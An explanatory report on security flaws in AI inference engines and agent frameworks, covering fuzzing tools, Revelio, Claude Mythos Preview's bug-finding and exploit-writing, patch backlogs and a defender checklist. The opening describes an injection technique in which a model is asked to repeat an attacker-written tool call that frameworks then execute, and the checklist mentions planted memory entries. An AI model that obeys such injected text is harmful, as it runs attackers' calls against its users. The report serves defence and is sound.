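Ananto and colleagues also found a simple way to pass exact text through the model. The attacker writes out a complete tool call and asks the model to repeat it, and the framework executes the repeated text as a real call. This worked in all six frameworks they tried, including LangGraph and CrewAI. The result gives developers less reason to expect that a model will garble an attacker's bytes before they reach a handler.

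Bugs triggered by deep nesting or long strings appear only with large inputs. XGrammar ran out of stack space at about 30,000 nested parentheses, and llama.cpp's tokenizer failed on a string of about 43,000 letters. Many fuzzers limit inputs to a few thousand bytes unless the developer raises the limit, so they would never produce inputs this large. A test that starts with one level of nesting and doubles it each time reaches 32,768 levels on its 16th try, which is deeper than the point where XGrammar failed.

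For model files, the useful tests set the counts, lengths, dimensions and offsets in the header to zero, the largest value the field can hold, or a value just past the end of the file. Another simple test is to cut a valid file short, which recreates the condition behind Bleeding Llama, where the file described more weights than it contained.

### Which inference engines get continuous fuzzing?

llama.cpp is in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects around the clock. GCVE's *osv-2024-1090* (2024) records one result, an invalid read in the code that frees a model, which the loading function had called.

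But the service has tested some parts of llama.cpp very little. In one fuzzer's coverage report, *Fuzz introspector* (2025), 98% of the 6,087 function calls in the code never ran. Nearly all of them were blocked at a single point in the function that loads a model. The fuzzer probably couldn't generate a file valid enough to get past that point, and a better seed file might fix this. A later report, *Fuzz introspector* (2026), gives about 71% coverage for the fuzzer that tests chat templates, but that fuzzer can reach only 17 functions.

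Language models can write some of the missing harnesses. Google got working harnesses for 160 of the 297 open-source projects it tried, with up to 29% more line coverage than the human-written ones. People can also write harnesses for neglected parts of the code. The researcher struct wrote one that calls the main loop of llama.cpp's feature for sharing work between machines. A zero in one field could disable that feature's bounds checks.

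The best public evidence for vLLM and a similar engine, SGLang, comes from a research tool called GRIEF. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, argue that testing one request at a time misses bugs that appear only when requests overlap. GRIEF therefore generates timed scripts in which clients send requests, wait, cancel and disconnect, then varies them by shifting the timings, adding or removing events, and splicing scripts together. Since a model's answers can vary for harmless reasons, GRIEF replays each suspicious script and dismisses a difference if the model had rated both words about equally likely.

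Eight hours of testing on each engine, with a small model, turned up 15 apparent vulnerabilities, and developers confirmed 10 of them. According to *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026), the total had reached 16 by July, and four had CVE numbers. One bug put a value from one user's request into another user's answer. Another let a valid request make other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first word. AddressSanitizer would probably miss both, because the engine can mix up two requests without touching memory it isn't allowed to use.

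The same kind of script would also suit temporal memory bugs that depend on the order of events, such as the use-after-free bugs in llama.cpp's sleep option and Bun's HTTP/2 code. A team could run such scripts against a sanitizer build, cancel requests at many points, and have the callbacks change the data the native code is using.

### Revelio: cheap guesses, then proof

Revelio, a tool from the University of California, Berkeley, uses language models to look for memory bugs in C and C++ projects. In the first of its two stages, a cheap model (Claude Haiku 4.5) reads every source file several times and lists possible bugs. Frequent errors are acceptable at this stage. Revelio then removes duplicates, checks which existing harnesses can reach the suspect code, and ranks what remains.

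A stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) then tries to write an input that triggers each of the best candidates. It runs the input, reads the sanitizer's output and tries again, up to five times. Revelio reports a bug only if a sanitizer detects it when the input runs again in a fresh process, so the model's output alone is not enough for a report.

Hou and colleagues ran Revelio on seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for five to eight years. These included the PDF reader Poppler and the image library libheif, the kind of code an agent uses to open an attachment from a stranger. Revelio found 19 new bugs for about $300 in total, with a median time of 65 minutes per project. By CVSS score, two were critical and five high, though the researchers expect about half to be minor.

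One of the critical bugs had been in OpenEXR, another image library, for ten years. If one entry in a list of names was longer than 255 bytes, the next entry had to begin with a two-byte number, but the code never checked that it contained at least two bytes. A fuzzer would have to build a valid file and a valid list, then put an entry shorter than two bytes right after one longer than 255, to trigger the bug by chance.

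The researchers also compared Revelio with general coding agents on 100 projects from CyberGym, a collection of known flaws:

| Tool | Bugs confirmed | Known bugs found, of 100 | Reports that were false | Cost per bug | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 175 | 69 | 0% | $9.10 | about $1,590 |
| Claude Code (mostly Opus 4.7) | 55 | 53 | 49% | $16.20 | about $890 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 39 | 39 | 60% | $8.96 | about $350 |
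| Sorcar (Opus 4.7) | 31 | 31 | 28% | $6.27 | about $190 |

Revelio found over four times as many bugs as Codex but also spent over four times as much, as the last column (number of bugs times cost per bug) shows. A smaller, fairer test used Sonnet 4.6 throughout and cost $100 to $118 per version. The model found 6 bugs with a bare prompt, 11 with a detailed prompt and 14 inside Revelio. Enforcing the two stages in code therefore helps, but the gain is smaller than the gap between Revelio and Codex.

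The 69% should also be read with caution, because the researchers told every tool which file contained the known bug. Revelio has no false reports partly because it counts only what a sanitizer confirms. Even so, 16 of the bugs it found in the seven projects were null-pointer bugs that the team chose not to report as security flaws. Revelio can't find bugs that sanitizers don't detect, and it can't test code that has no harness.

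### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at hacking. The company at first gave it only to selected organizations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search method. The model ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then examine different files in an isolated container, where they can run the program, and a final copy checks whether each reported bug is real and important. AddressSanitizer separates real memory bugs from false reports.

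In FFmpeg, the model found a bug that people and fuzzers had missed for 16 years. The H.264 decoder numbers the slices of a picture and records which slice each part belongs to, using 65,535 to mean "none". If a picture has 65,536 slices, the last one gets that number, and the decoder treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes out of bounds. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per picture, and adding more rarely helps a fuzzer reach new code, because the thousandth slice takes the same branches as the tenth. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other bugs. Carlini and colleagues think the slice bug would be hard to exploit.

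The bigger change was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for flaws Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox's JavaScript engine twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found clearer evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead in writing exploits than in finding bugs. On benchmarks that mostly test exploit writing, the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with the same funding. On curl, which developers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports.

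According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had found 23,019 suspected flaws by 22 May. People had assessed 1,752 of those that Anthropic's model rated high or critical in severity, and confirmed 91% as real. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The security writer Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details needed to judge such figures.

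The gap between findings and fixes later widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 2 November. That is a fix rate of under 1%, but it is unfair to the maintainers because Anthropic hadn't told them about most of the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* lists 4,866 reported flaws without a recorded fix, so about 4% of reported flaws had one. Even 4% is probably too low, since VulnCheck also found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic.

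None of these totals counts agent software separately. The closest example is Ollama, where a researcher using AI tools found what appears to be the flaw Cyera had already reported.

### Does cheaper discovery help attackers or defenders?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. People once worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they now protect much of the world's open-source code. A developer can scan a program before releasing it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. The modest result on curl also fits this view, since a well-audited program may have few bugs left to find.

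Attackers benefit from the delay between a fix's release and its installation, because the published fix shows them where to look. Mythos Preview used public information about known Linux flaws to build an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. This took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Writing such an exploit used to take a skilled person days or weeks, which gave some protection to users who were slow to update.

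The people who write fixes are also overloaded. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers for many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give its volunteers a rest. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the foundation still published 34 records that September, its highest monthly total so far.

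The more often attackers and defenders find the same bugs, the more useful each fix is and the riskier it is to delay one, because attackers may already know about the bug. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) relays a warning from OpenSSH's developers, who have seen several cases where a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. The developers responded by releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up.

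So far, known attacks haven't risen as fast as known flaws. Hackaday reports about 95,000 CVE records for the year to mid-November, of which about 200 were on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. That list includes only vulnerabilities that someone noticed being exploited, and it could easily miss a hard-to-detect leak like Bleeding Llama. For a browser that updates itself, easier bug discovery probably already helps the defender. Agent software is in a worse position because its developers copy native libraries into their packages and often update the copies late.

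### Confirming a report

Before changing code because of a report, a team should reproduce the bug by building the exact version named in the report with a sanitizer and running the supplied input, then repeating the test on the fixed version. Only the first run should fail. If both fail, the fix may be incomplete. If neither fails, the bug may depend on a particular platform or setting, or somebody may have invented it, as with the fabricated SQLite records.

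Reports from a capable AI tool also need to be reproduced. According to VulnCheck, by early November curl's developers had rejected 19 of 34 published Glasswing reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Reproduction matters less when the vendor has already released a fix that is easy to install, because little effort is wasted if the update proves unnecessary.

### Finding every copy of a library

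A list of declared dependencies isn't enough. On a Linux machine with vLLM's video support, for example, these two commands give different answers:

```sh
pip list                            # lists OpenCV, but not FFmpeg
find site-packages -name "*.so*"    # lists the FFmpeg files inside OpenCV
```

Even the second command misses libraries compiled into a larger program, as Brotli was in Bun. To find those, the team needs the vendor's list of components, often called a software bill of materials, or a scanner that recognises libraries by their contents.

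The same flaw may be present in several programs that share code. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* describes ten flaws in llama.cpp and names Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the many programs built on that engine. Agents can also contain other agents. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute found a business product whose newest version included an old copy of OpenClaw with a known login bypass. The product's developers had bundled OpenClaw as a finished program, which made it hard for them to patch it themselves.

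Scanners that match components against CVE records also miss flaws that have no record yet. A delay in assigning Bleeding Llama a CVE number hid it from these scanners for more than two months, according to @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026). Teams that run an inference engine should therefore read its release notes or install every release.

### Testing whether an attacker can reach the flaw

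A team with hundreds of possible updates has to decide which to install first. A server whose model accepts only text can't pass a video to FFmpeg, so a flaw in a video decoder is less urgent there. The team can test this by sending a harmless file in the affected format and checking whether the decoder runs.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a stricter test for flaws behind a tool call. It traces how an argument could reach the dangerous code, then tries to make a real agent send such an argument. A successful attempt proves the flaw is dangerous, but a failed one proves much less, since another model might comply or an attacker might forge the call. Reachability is a sensible basis for deciding which flaws to patch first, but a lack of it is a poor reason to leave a flaw unpatched permanently, because someone may later turn the affected feature on.

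### Fixing the check and updating sooner

The first patch for vLLM's prompt embeddings changed a default but didn't add the missing check. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar, older case in the same project. An optional part of vLLM unpickled data from the network, which could let an attacker run code. The developers made a different engine the default and didn't fix the old one.

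This flaw, which isn't a memory bug, had also spread through copied code. SGLang took the faulty file from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. A developer who fixes a missing check should search for the same code elsewhere, including in other projects. They should also check the nearby code, which may contain more mistakes, since llama.cpp had repeated overflows in one source file. They should then keep the malformed input from the bug report as a permanent test.

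Anthropic and Carlini et al. both advise shorter patch cycles. In practice, this means updating automatically where a failed update would do little harm, and running a quick test before installing updates elsewhere. An update has no effect while a server is still running the old program. If there are too many updates to install at once, CISA's list of exploited flaws is a good place to start. US federal agencies had three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw added to the list in November 2026.

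### A checklist for a team that runs agents

The first items take little time and remove the most exposure.

1. Block outside access to model servers and tool bridges, and require a password or key. Ollama and Ruflo accepted commands from anyone who could reach them.
2. List every native library, including copies inside packages. vLLM's video flaw was in an FFmpeg that came with OpenCV.
3. Update whatever opens strangers' data, starting with the browser. Testers took over AI companies' servers through versions of Chrome that were about two years old.
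4. Remove or turn off formats and features that nobody uses. Most vLLM users had a video decoder they never needed.
5. Move decoders into processes without keys or network access, and keep keys out of the agent. Ruflo's container held the model providers' keys.
6. Check lengths, signs and ranges in each native handler, whatever the schema promises. llama.cpp's server accepted a negative `n_discard` and wrote outside its buffer.
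7. Follow release notes as well as CVE records. Bleeding Llama's record appeared 68 days after the fix.
8. Reproduce a report before rewriting code because of it. Of 55 advisories from one GitHub account, 54 were inventions.
9. Add the missing check, keep the malformed input as a test, and look for the same mistake nearby. llama.cpp fixed one overflow in its GGUF reader and left another in the same file.
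10. Fuzz native code with a sanitizer, using oversized, truncated and cancelled requests. Bun's round-the-clock fuzzing still missed callbacks that freed memory in use.
11. After a possible intrusion, isolate the server, replace its keys and check the agent's stored notes. Updating Ruflo didn't remove planted lessons.
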